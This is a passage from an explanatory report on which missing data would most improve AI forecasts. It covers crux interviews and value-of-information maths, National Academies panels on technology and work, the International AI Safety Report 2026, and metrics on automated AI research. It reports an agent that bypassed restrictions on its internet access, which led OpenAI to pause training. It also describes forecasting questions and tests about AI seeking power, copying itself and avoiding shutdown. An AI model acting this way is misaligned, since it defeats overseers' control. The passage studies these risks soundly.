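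It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the exercise for AI forecasting. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is similar, but it had only one round of scoring and covered technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 responded, and asked them to rate research areas from a list of 105. They defined their scales more precisely than the 2020 study did. They called an area important if success in it would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

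The area with the highest combined score was how abilities emerge as models grow, which O'Brien and colleagues classed as capability forecasting. It received a perfect 5.00 for importance, but from only three raters. The survey had more than four times as many raters as the 2020 study, but they were spread over so many areas that each area received only about five assessments on average.

A larger Delphi study is possible now. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study that ranked risks rather than research questions. If experts' scores varied as much as in 2020, each question would need about 35 ratings for a gap of 0.36 to equal two standard errors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited too few people to get that many ratings, even if everyone had rated every question.

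## Interviews that search for the most informative questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked experts what event would change their forecast, and by how much. In a Delphi study, by contrast, experts can call a question important without saying what they would do with the answer. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a disputed matter. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for cruxes about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

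The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023. Its main tool was the *conditional tree*, a set of linked forecasting questions chosen because their answers would change the forecast of a later outcome. One group of forecasters gave extinction from AI an average chance of 0.94%. They would raise this to 6.21% if two things happened: experts came to think that small groups could soon make an extinction-level pathogen, and AI caused more than a million deaths and the world did little to prevent a recurrence. If neither happened, they would roughly halve the 0.94% figure.

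### From an interview to a question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks, whom they found through their funder and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. To include more people who thought the risk was low, the researchers added three *superforecasters*, generalist forecasters with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first forecast the chance of extinction, then suggested events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that forecast a lot. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewee chose the best one and said what their forecast would be if it happened, then did the same for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Even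 so, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller but more likely ones, and McCaslin and colleagues thought their technique might have encouraged this.

The institute's staff turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. This spared the experts work that takes time and practice, but some of their meaning got lost. For example, one expert imagined AI locking many people out of an important part of public life, perhaps through a blacklist, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will have done at least one of several things, such as keeping 5% of citizens of voting age from voting in a national election. It has clear thresholds but leaves out the response. Someone who thinks such a scandal would frighten governments into regulating AI might lower their forecast of extinction if the answer were yes, but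 raise it if the expert's full scenario happened.

### How much an answer is worth

To calculate the value of information of a yes-or-no question, a forecaster needs four probabilities. Let p be the current forecast of the outcome, q the chance that the answer is yes, a the forecast after a yes, and b the forecast after a no. With squared error as the penalty for a bad forecast, the value is:

q(a − p)² + (1 − q)(b − p)²

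This is the average squared change in the forecast, weighted by how likely each answer is. If the forecaster's probabilities are sound, it is also how much learning the answer should reduce their squared error on average. Its maximum is p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast, and it reaches that maximum when the answer reveals the outcome itself.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and sees a 20% chance of some serious warning sign. The sign would raise the forecast to 13%, and its absence would lower it to 3%. The value of learning whether the sign appears is 0.2 × 0.08² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0016, or about 3.4% of the maximum, 0.0475. A benchmark result that is equally likely to be good or bad, and would move the forecast to 6% or 4%, has a value of 0.0001, or 0.2% of the maximum. Learning about the warning sign is therefore worth 16 times as much as learning the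 benchmark result, even though the sign probably won't appear.

The four numbers have to be consistent, because the current forecast must be the weighted average of the two later ones: p = qa + (1 − q)b. The forecasters in the study often broke this rule at first. For example, if an event has a 30% chance of happening, and extinction has a 5% chance if that event happens, then the overall chance of extinction must be at least 1.5%, so a forecast of 1% is inconsistent.

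McCaslin and colleagues used a logarithmic measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in place of squared error. For a forecast that moves from p to x, it is:

D(x, p) = x ln(x / p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x) / (1 − p))

The value of a question is then q·D(a, p) + (1 − q)·D(b, p). They divided this by the value of learning the outcome itself, which on this measure is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The table shows both measures for the two examples above and for one superforecaster's answer about the blacklist question, with the forecast after a "no" calculated from the other three numbers.

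| Case | p | q | a | b | Squared error, share of maximum | Logarithmic, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 5% | 20% | 13% | 3% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| Benchmark result | 5% | 50% | 6% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| One superforecaster on the blacklist question | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 4.9% | 25% |

Both measures rank the three cases in the same order, but the logarithmic one gives much more weight to a hundredfold jump from a tiny starting point. That may be right for someone worried about rare disasters, but it also allows a single person who expects a very unlikely event to change their forecast hugely to dominate an average.

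### The comparison with popular questions

Eight superforecasters, who on average put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25%, then rated the questions. They first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these quick answers, and rankings from colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well, to draw up a shortlist. The superforecasters then had about 20 minutes for each remaining question. They gave full ratings to 13 questions from the interviews and 10 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

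The platform questions came from a set of 265 about AI, all with deadlines in 2027 or later. McCaslin and colleagues mostly took those with the most users. They left out questions directly about extinction and limited how many came from well-known authors, whose followers inflate the user count. The ten chosen included whether AI will be able to make a full-length film on request, whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess, and whether robots will reach the RoboCup organisation's ultimate goal in football.

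Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, the interview questions averaged about 1.2% of the maximum value and the platform questions a little over 0.1%. McCaslin and colleagues report that these interview questions were nine times as informative (p = .025), meaning that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real difference. For questions with later deadlines, the gap was elevenfold but not statistically significant (p = .10). Correcting for the two tests doubles the first p-value to .05, the usual threshold.

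The comparison is biased towards the interview questions, because the researchers chose most of them for their high scores in the quick round but chose the platform questions for their popularity. It would have been fairer to put all 265 platform questions through the same quick round and compare the best of each set. As a check, the researchers also included two interview questions picked at random from those that did badly in the quick round. One, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement, scored 0.02%, below most of the platform questions. The other, about failing institutions, scored 0.26%, about the same as the best of the platform questions. So the study is better evidence for the whole procedure of interviewing, writing and screening than for the interviews alone.

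The platforms were not trying to find informative questions about extinction either, and people may enjoy forecasting AI films or care about them for their own sake. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this. It is therefore unsurprising that a deliberate search for informative questions did better on a measure of informativeness.

The scores for individual questions are unreliable, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant. The blacklist question, for example, averaged 3.55% across eight people, but the superforecaster in the table above gave answers worth 25%, and the other seven people averaged about 0.5%. The standard error of the average is at least three percentage points, nearly as large as the average. Replacing the superforecaster's answer with the average of the others would cut the ninefold advantage to about sixfold, so the general finding holds,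 but the question's place at the top of the 2030 list is much less certain.

People also disagreed with their own earlier answers. For questions with deadlines up to 2030, the correlation between values from the quick round and the longer survey two months later was 0.03, or essentially none. For example, every superforecaster's answers in the quick round gave a value of zero to a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, but that question ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. For questions with later deadlines, the correlation was 0.99, but one person's extreme answers in both rounds probably account for much of that.

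### The leading questions in late 2026

These five questions scored highest with the superforecasters.

| Question | Deadline | Average chance of a yes | Average value, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally causes over a million deaths, and the response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% |
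| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% |
| Experts judge an extinction-level pathogen possible and affordable | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% |

The first question had dropped out after the quick round, and the researchers added it back for a later survey. In the quick round they had ranked questions by the superforecasters' median, which one extreme answer barely changes, but they used the mean for the final scores. They defend the mean by arguing that one unusual opinion in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. This is reasonable, but seven respondents are too few to show whether an unusual opinion represents a faction or just one person.

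All five deadlines are still years away. Nothing like the million-death event has happened. The answer to the revenue question could already be no, because revenue has to double in *every* two-year period from 2023, and the first has ended. The answer is no if none of the four market research firms named in the question reports a doubling for that period.

The question about seeking power may have come close to resolving as a yes in September 2026, when OpenAI paused training after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. Acting to get around developers' attempts to restrict a system is one of the behaviours that count. A pause is probably not an attempt to "disable or destroy" a system, so this looks like a no for now. But a question written to capture a frightening event could resolve as a yes because of a milder one, and the forecasters might then change their view of extinction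 by less than they had predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again as the questions resolve to see whether their views change as predicted.

The best-scoring platform question, at 0.28%, is whether OpenAI will announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the core technical problems of *aligning* superintelligent AI, or making sure the AI pursues the goals people intend.

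### Two groups with different cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and by video, and proposed cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

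The sceptics and the worried group hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The two groups could summarise each other's reasoning well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. More research on one group's uncertainties would often not change the other's views.

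One of the strongest cruxes, which mattered to both groups, was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration of such abilities, while the worried group would take some comfort from years of progress without one.

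The institute also estimated how much answering a question should narrow the disagreement, a measure it calls the value of discrimination. One of the top cruxes was expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of opponents. Most of the disagreement concerned what happens after 2030. The median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Surveys and benchmarks in the next few years can't settle that difference, though they might show whose short-term forecasts deserve more trust.

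Data from the conditional trees study seem to support this. Eleven worried experts rated random selections of the shortlisted questions, so each question received four to six answers. Their top question was whether aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, would still not exist by 2070. It scored 14.7% among the experts and 0.37% among the superforecasters. Both groups rated 13 of the questions, and the correlation between their rankings is about 0.03. The question about pathogens, for example, ranked fourth among the superforecasters and twelfth among the experts.

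That number is weak evidence of a difference between the groups, because the superforecasters' own answers to the 2030 questions were just as poorly correlated from one round to the next. Random noise alone could produce a gap this large. The two studies also share participants, since all eight superforecasters took part in the adversarial collaboration and the experts came from its list of candidates. The collaboration provides better evidence because its participants had weeks to explain what would change their minds.

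A group's answers can conflict from one study to another on whether an event raises or lowers the risk. The experts in the trees study thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI shut many people out of public life. A reader asked why such a warning wouldn't reduce the risk by spurring governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that in the adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same people, the worried group would have lowered its estimate after escalating disasters that killed many people or did great damage. It suggested that the difference might come from the wording or from the small number of people who answered.

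This makes it hard to produce a single ranked list of missing data. An average across worried and sceptical people depends on how many of each take part, and a middling average can hide a question that matters a great deal to one side. It would be more useful to publish a list for each group and mark the entries that appear on both. In the trees study, three of the 13 questions were in the top half for both groups: the ones about people shut out of public life and AI seeking power, and one about heavy spending on AI while alignment remains difficult and politicians pay little attention to safety.

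A ranking also holds for only one forecasting target. Commonly discussed topics, including AI's near-term economic effects, were not strong cruxes for existential catastrophe, but an economist who forecasts employment would probably put those effects at the top. Researchers who list "the most important missing data on AI" therefore need to name the forecast they want to improve.

A reader can't simply add up the values of the top few questions, because if two questions tend to resolve the same way, the answer to one gives away much of the other. The institute noted that AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI in a world where METR finds AI seeking power, but it had not measured how strongly such questions were linked. In the trees study, seven superforecasters rated all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. They would be 10.7 times as worried if all four events happened,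 far less than if each event multiplied the risk independently. Rating every combination would be impractical for 75 questions, since the number of combinations would have 23 digits.

### From a crux to a request for data

Most of these cruxes are events that have not happened, so a statistical office cannot collect data on them. Someone has to work out which quantities would show that one is coming, and who has that data.

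The answer to the question about people shut out of public life is yes if, for example, AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's population from a substantial part of their money for a year or more. McCaslin and colleagues mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime. If each account belonged to a different person, that was about 1.2% of the British population. But this count is little help to a forecaster because data are missing on how many people lost access, for how long, and whether an AI system made the decision. A financial regulator could fill this gap by asking banks to report that information every year.

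The pathogen question needs a survey. It resolves yes if, by 2030, at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists think that people will probably be able to create a pathogen that threatens human extinction within 70 years, and at least 30% think it could probably be done for under $5 million. A funder could run the survey now and repeat it each year, so that forecasters could see whether opinion was moving towards the thresholds, even if it never reached them.

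The request for data from METR's tests for dangerous abilities has to cover tests that find nothing. If the question resolved no in 2030, the worried group would be reassured only if someone had kept testing the strongest models, because it would also resolve no if companies stopped giving testers access. A useful request therefore asks for regular tests and for publication of which models the testers examined, how hard they looked and what they did not find.

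Some of the most valuable answers would come far too late to be useful. The worried experts' questions for 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum value, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). One of the later questions is whether aligned AGI will exist by 2070. Its criteria include things that could be measured every year, such as scores on alignment tests and safety researchers' confidence in a given system. These early measurements would be worth less than the final answer, though the study doesn't estimate how much less. It also doesn't calculate value per dollar, so a funder would still have to do that.

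The procedure takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues had to conduct 24 interviews, write up the results and persuade busy experts to make unfamiliar forecasts. The experts were much more eager to suggest questions than to rate them. For future studies, the researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models for some of the work.

Language models have become much better forecasters since then. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a July 2026 analysis by the institute suggested AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on an evolving set of questions. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, and experts still thought they trailed the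 top superforecasters. A language model could probably draft and screen thousands of candidate questions cheaply, but for now people should check its estimates of how much each answer would change a forecast.

Even an accurate conditional forecast does not show what causes the outcome. A government that banned AI from freezing bank accounts might remove a warning sign without reducing the danger. Someone choosing a policy therefore needs to know whether an indicator contributes to the risk or only correlates with it, but someone choosing what to measure often doesn't, because correlation is enough to make an indicator useful.

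## Gaps named in consensus reports by expert panels

Members of a consensus panel must agree on a single text, whereas experts in a survey or interview answer individually. Governments commission such panels when they want advice that a whole group endorses. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine is a private institution that advises the country on science. Its committees have listed missing data in two reports on technology and work. An international group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has described gaps in the evidence on AI's progress and risks.

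### How a committee reaches agreement

To start a National Academies study, a sponsor and the institution's staff agree on the questions, duration and cost, and a committee of the governing board has to approve them, according to the National Academies' description of the process. The questions go into a *statement of task*, which also determines what expertise the study committee needs. The members then meet, hear from outside experts, read the literature and write the report together.

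Other experts, whose names the committee does not yet know, review the draft. The National Academies ask them whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. The draft should address every part of the statement of task without going beyond it or the committee's expertise. Reviewers do not see the final draft before release, and the Academies do not ask them to endorse it. The consensus is therefore among the committee members, usually about a dozen people.

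The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, funded the National Academies' report *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017). The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell chaired the committee of 13, which first met in June 2015. The committee's task was to assess how technology and work affect each other and to set out a research agenda.

Congress requested the follow-up, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), in a defence act, and the National Science Foundation again funded it. The committee released the report in November 2024, as Wladawski-Berger notes in an article of the same title. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell again chaired the committee, and two other members had also served on the first one, so four of the ten members were judging progress on a list they had helped to write.

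### From "flying blind" to "enormous progress"

Spice's *Policymakers "Flying Blind" Into Future of Work* quotes Mitchell and Brynjolfsson, who said of the 2017 findings that policymakers were "flying blind into what has been called the fourth industrial revolution". The committee had found many anecdotes about technology changing work, but surprisingly little data to show which of them reflected national trends.

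The second committee reported "enormous progress" in the available data. The table lists five of the gaps from 2017, what the second committee found about each, and the situation in 2026. The last column is based mostly on Aguirre's catalogue of data sources.

| Gap named in 2017 | State in the later report | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official surveys gave little detail on how technology was changing workplaces | The Census Bureau started a large survey with questions on advanced technology in 2018, and added AI to a fortnightly survey in 2023 | The fortnightly survey asks some 165,000 firms about AI |
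| Household surveys needed questions on how technology affects workers | The committee suggested occasional sets of questions on AI | Aguirre found no regular survey of AI use by occupation, and proposed a monthly question |
| Researchers needed to connect a firm's technology with what happened to its workers | The Census Bureau can link its own records, but researchers usually cannot combine several agencies' data | Researchers rarely link surveys of AI adoption to employment records |
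| Companies kept valuable data on jobs and pay to themselves | Some companies give researchers access, case by case | Researchers have used payroll records and 62 million résumés |
| Nobody had a uniform way to track what technology could do | The committee called for tracking of AI's progress in near real time | METR's time horizon covers mostly software tasks with checkable results |

Data on firms improved most. The new survey, the Annual Business Survey, covered 850,000 firms in its first year and about 300,000 in each round since. It found that only 3.2% of American firms used AI in production between 2016 and 2018, but that these firms employed 12.6% of workers. The share of firms could therefore understate the share of people who worked alongside AI by a factor of up to four, depending on how many employees of those firms used it.

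Household surveys have changed much less. In 2017 the committee suggested adding questions about technology to the Current Population Survey, and Aguirre would add a question on AI to the same survey, so researchers have been listing this gap for most of a decade. The second committee doubted that a firm could describe in a questionnaire which tasks its employees use AI for, and thought this information would probably have to come from the employees.

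It is hard to tell how much the 2017 report contributed to the new data. Brynjolfsson led the research team that helped design the technology questions in the 2018 business survey, and Daron Acemoglu, another member of the first committee, led the team for 2019. Their direct work with the Census Bureau may have mattered more than anything they had published. The survey also grew out of several older ones, and the National Academies' second committee described it as progress but did not attribute it to the first report. The effect of the report's research agenda is also hard to judge. The first committee noted that the agenda's themes fitted a programme on work and technology that the committee's sponsor, the National Science Foundation, had already announced in 2016.

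### The gaps that stayed open

The Census Bureau builds its list of American businesses partly from tax records, which the law bars it from sharing with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that publishes the employment figures. The two agencies therefore keep separate lists, and researchers have found substantial discrepancies between them in the amount of economic activity recorded by place and industry. The National Academies' first committee called access to tax data for the statistical agencies a critical step. The second committee, whose report Congress had requested, reported that Congress had still not passed the necessary legislation.

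Independent contractors are a harder case, because the survey that was supposed to help has already been run. The 2017 committee wanted to know how many people worked through platforms such as Uber, and saw an important opportunity in a planned supplement to the household survey, the first of its kind since 2005. The Bureau of Labor Statistics ran the supplement that year, but many people misunderstood the questions. Some contractors, for example, report that they are ordinary employees. The 2017 committee already knew of this confusion from a study that compared survey answers with administrative records, so it might have expected less from a survey.

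Tax records show more of this work, but figures based on them come out late. The Census Bureau did not publish its 2020 figures on businesses without employees until the summer of 2023, so anyone forecasting whether AI would push people into freelance work would have had to start from data about three years old. Adding contractors to the records that link workers to employers is one of the few items the National Academies called a "high priority" in the 2017 report.

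Many exposure measures start from task data in O\*NET, a government database that describes the skills and tasks in about 1,000 occupations. The first committee warned that its classifications are not comparable from year to year, because the questionnaire and job codes change and only some occupations get an update each year. A change in an occupation's listed skills may therefore reflect a new questionnaire rather than a change in the work. The second committee still found the process too slow for a time of rapid change. It imagined a regular "task report", like the monthly jobs report, to show which tasks people and machines were doing.

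The second committee put more emphasis on *intangible capital*, which includes the training and reorganisation a firm needs before it benefits from a new technology. Forecasts of output depend on it. If a firm spends a year redesigning its work around AI, official statistics count the staff's time as a cost but leave out most of the lasting value of the new arrangement. The firm looks less productive at first, and a forecaster might wrongly conclude that AI does not help. Nobody knows yet which changes successful users of AI will make, and economists identified the changes that went with the computers of the 1980s and 1990s only in retrospect. A statistical office therefore could not simply add this item to a form.

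The first committee also proposed an "AI progress index", which would combine scores on standard benchmarks in areas such as image recognition, driving, games, legal advice and conversation. An index with contents fixed in 2017 would probably have become outdated. The National Academies later admitted that the committee had not foreseen how quickly language models would arrive, or how long driverless cars would take. The index would have included both conversation and driving, but its usefulness would have depended on the weight given to each, and ImageNet, the image benchmark the committee suggested, has little to do with writing a contract. A question about whether a firm uses AI stays useful for longer, although the meaning of "yes" changes with the technology.

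### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for a regular review of the science on *general-purpose AI*, systems that can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The independent experts had full discretion over the content, so governments could comment on findings but not remove them.

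The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. This is a reason to collect data sooner, but it applies to every risk in the report, so it does not help decide which data to collect first.

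A more specific problem is what the panel calls the "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The panel adds that nobody knows whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes a passage saying that these gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim". The data needed to measure the evaluation gap can be specified. For example, a company could publish a model's benchmark scores together with its success rate on a random sample of real work. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks provide half of such a comparison, but only for one company and one kind of work.

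The report describes three outcomes as plausible for the pace of AI progress between February 2026 and 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy run short. It could continue at current rates, or it could accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The law firm Wiggin quotes this passage in its summary. These examples suggest measuring the supply of training data, the energy available to data centres, and how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. METR has estimated the last of these, but only for Anthropic and with a wide margin of error.

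The range is less informative than it looks, because even "current rates" can mean very different things. Suppose progress means growth in METR's time horizon, starting from 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubles every 196 days, the average since 2019, it will reach about 1,900 hours at the start of 2030, or just under one work-year. If it doubles every 89 days, the rate since 2024, it will reach about 800,000 hours, or 400 work-years. METR's tests could not verify a number anywhere near that size, and few people would seriously forecast it. But both calculations continue a rate that METR has published, so a forecaster needs to know which measure and period "current rates" refers to.

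The quoted passage does not give probabilities either, so a reader cannot use it to calculate the value of information. "Plausible" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance of a slowdown. But with more than 100 contributors, any single set of probabilities might have hidden real disagreement, which a wide range at least reflects.

The evidence on jobs was mixed in early 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, early studies suggested that demand had fallen for work that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, and risen for complementary skills such as machine learning programming. These findings help forecast demand in those occupations but do not establish the net effect on employment. To estimate that effect, an economist would need to know how many people work in each group, how much demand changed,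 and where the displaced writers and translators went. These are largely the links between technology and workers that the National Academies found missing.

### Why panels rarely rank what is missing

The first National Academies committee set out eight research themes, ranging from technology inside firms to education and the public's acceptance of automation. It listed more than 40 research questions, many of them very broad, under these themes. It did not rank the themes by importance or estimate their costs, though it recognised that new government data collection "would most likely require additional resources".

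The committee explained that concrete policy recommendations were outside its charge, and that it wanted to identify areas that needed attention and suggest ways to understand them better. This justifies the absence of policy recommendations but does not explain the lack of a ranking, because the charge included a research agenda, which can set priorities. Perhaps the members found it easier to agree on a long list than on an order. A ranking would have required economists and people who study workplaces firsthand to place some of their own questions below the other group's.

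The second committee presented its ideas as "opportunities". One was an independent, government-chartered non-profit through which companies and agencies could share and analyse data. Another was a dashboard of economic and social indicators that would show whether AI was becoming much more powerful and widespread. The National Academies did not estimate what the opportunities would cost or prioritise them. Workshift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers* says the committee could have taken a more active position with its recommendations.

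The International AI Safety Report also does not recommend policies. It aims to bring together the scientific evidence that policymakers need, according to *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Leaving out recommendations probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to accept the same description of the evidence, but it also means that nobody in particular has to fill the gaps.

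Panels sometimes name who should act, but not always precisely. The 2017 recommendation was addressed broadly to "federal agencies or other organizations" that sponsor research or collect data. The second committee was much more precise in its chapter on measurement. It asked for a change in the law on sharing business data, suggested regular AI questions in the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, and pointed out that the Bureau could identify new AI businesses from what founders write on their applications. An official could start identifying these businesses without waiting for the law to change. The concluding chapter, however, gives only general advice to improve data collection, so someone who reads only that chapter would miss the specific requests.

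The committees' breadth produced items that forecasters' lists lack. The first committee included researchers who study workplaces by spending long periods in them, and it recommended such fieldwork alongside large surveys. Fieldwork can show why a firm bought a system and whether staff use it, which helps a statistical office write better questions. The second committee included Nela Richardson of the payroll company ADP, and one of the committee's reviewers worked at the Census Bureau. People with that experience are more likely to know which data already exist and what prevents others from using them. They may also favour the sources they know, so it helps that the members' employers are disclosed.

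Reaching agreement takes time. The second committee released its report about 20 months after its first in-person meeting, and a committee working at this speed would struggle to describe the latest AI models. Consensus reports are better suited to gaps like the restrictions on tax data, which had hardly changed since 2017. The obstacle in such cases is a law or an agency's budget, and the backing of a respected institution might help.

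A committee could show its priorities without dropping any gaps from its agreed list. Once the members agree on the text, each could privately score every gap for importance and cost, as in a Delphi study, and the report could include the average scores and their spread. The sponsor would be wise to request this in the statement of task, because reviewers check the draft against that statement.

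## Missing data on AI systems that do AI research

The International AI Safety Report listed AI that speeds up AI research as one reason progress might accelerate before 2030. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are very sensitive to this possibility. Suppose a target is ten doublings of some capability away, and the first doubling will take 100 days. If every doubling takes 100 days, AI reaches the target in 1,000 days. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 650 days, and if each takes 10% more, it is about 1,590 days.

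Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI's acceleration of AI research would sustain itself. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms, but easy discoveries run out. The acceleration continues without extra researchers or chips if a 1% improvement in existing algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the increase is well below 1%, so companies need more and more researchers to keep growth steady.

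A forecaster can't tell from the trend alone whether AI has passed this threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold that AI development could cross before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as a burst of spending on chips. To tell these cases apart, forecasters need data on how AI companies do their research.

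### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues derived their metrics from a model of how automated research affects the pace of AI progress and people's ability to oversee it. For example, automation might leave fewer researchers to check what AI systems do, or it might free researchers to spend more time checking. Data on headcount and how researchers spend their time would help show which is happening. Chan and colleagues also drew on a preliminary workshop and survey.

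Researchers found that most of the existing data came from benchmarks, which mainly cover software engineering and may not reflect how much AI helps in practice. They also found very little data on the consequences of automating AI research, such as whether safety teams gain as much from AI as the teams that make models more capable.

The table lists the 14 metrics, with some of the oversight metrics combined. The last column shows how sensitive the authors judge the information to be for a company.

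| Metric | What it measures | Who holds the data | Main flaws | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | How well AI does on coding, experiments and replication of papers | Companies and outside testers | Tasks are tidier than real research, and answers can leak into training data | Low |
| Comparisons with people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whoever runs the experiment | Expensive, and results depend on the skill of the people | Low to moderate |
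| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Companies; outsiders can estimate it | Doesn't show what caused the fall, or whether the best possible score is rising | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up each kind of task | Companies | Subjective; people may leave out tasks that they no longer do | Low |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI proposed, analysed or effectively made a decision | Companies | Staff may understate AI's role | High |
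| Researchers' time | Share of time spent on coding, experiments, directing AI and checking its work | Companies, if they install tracking software | Misses mental effort and thinking away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Researchers' headcount and performance | Number of researchers by team and seniority, and how much their output varies | Companies; outsiders can see some hiring | Changes with funding and strategy as well as automation | Moderate to high |
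| Use of computing power | Shares for training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Companies | Companies may define the categories differently | High |
| Capital's share of research spending | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Companies | Also rises with chip prices and larger training runs | Moderate |
| Permissions | What AI systems may do without human approval | Companies | Practice may differ from the written rules | Moderate to high |
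| Tests of oversight and AI behaviour (two metrics) | Whether monitoring works, and how AI systems behave in tests | Companies and outside testers | Tests may not resemble real work | Low to moderate |
| Records of errors and incidents (two metrics) | What went wrong in real work, and how people found out | Companies | Nobody can count what nobody noticed | Moderate to high |

Capital's share is easy to calculate from a company's accounts but hard to interpret. If a company spends $3 billion on computing power for research and $1 billion on salaries and everything else, capital's share is 75%. If chip prices then double and the company buys the same amount, the share rises to 86%, although AI does no more of the work. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the share together with a breakdown of how the computing power is used, which would show whether the money went on AI systems doing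 research or on bigger training runs.

Data on how researchers spend their time is harder to collect but more directly related to automation. Software could sort what is on a researcher's screen into categories. If researchers spent much less time writing code and much more time directing and checking AI systems, that would be strong evidence that AI had taken over some of their work.

Even a complete set of these metrics might give little warning of a sudden acceleration. Suppose AI can do nine of the ten steps in a research project, but people still have to do the tenth and can't do it any faster. The metrics would show extensive automation, even though progress had sped up only a little. Automating the last step could then speed up progress enormously while barely changing the metrics. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that many of their metrics only show automation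 that has already happened.

Starting from a model makes it easier to see why each number matters, but the list can't include anything the model leaves out. One omission is the time between a better AI model and the successor it helps to build. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can't go to infinity at a fixed date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. None of the 14 metrics covers it, though a company could report the dates it began and finished training each AI model.

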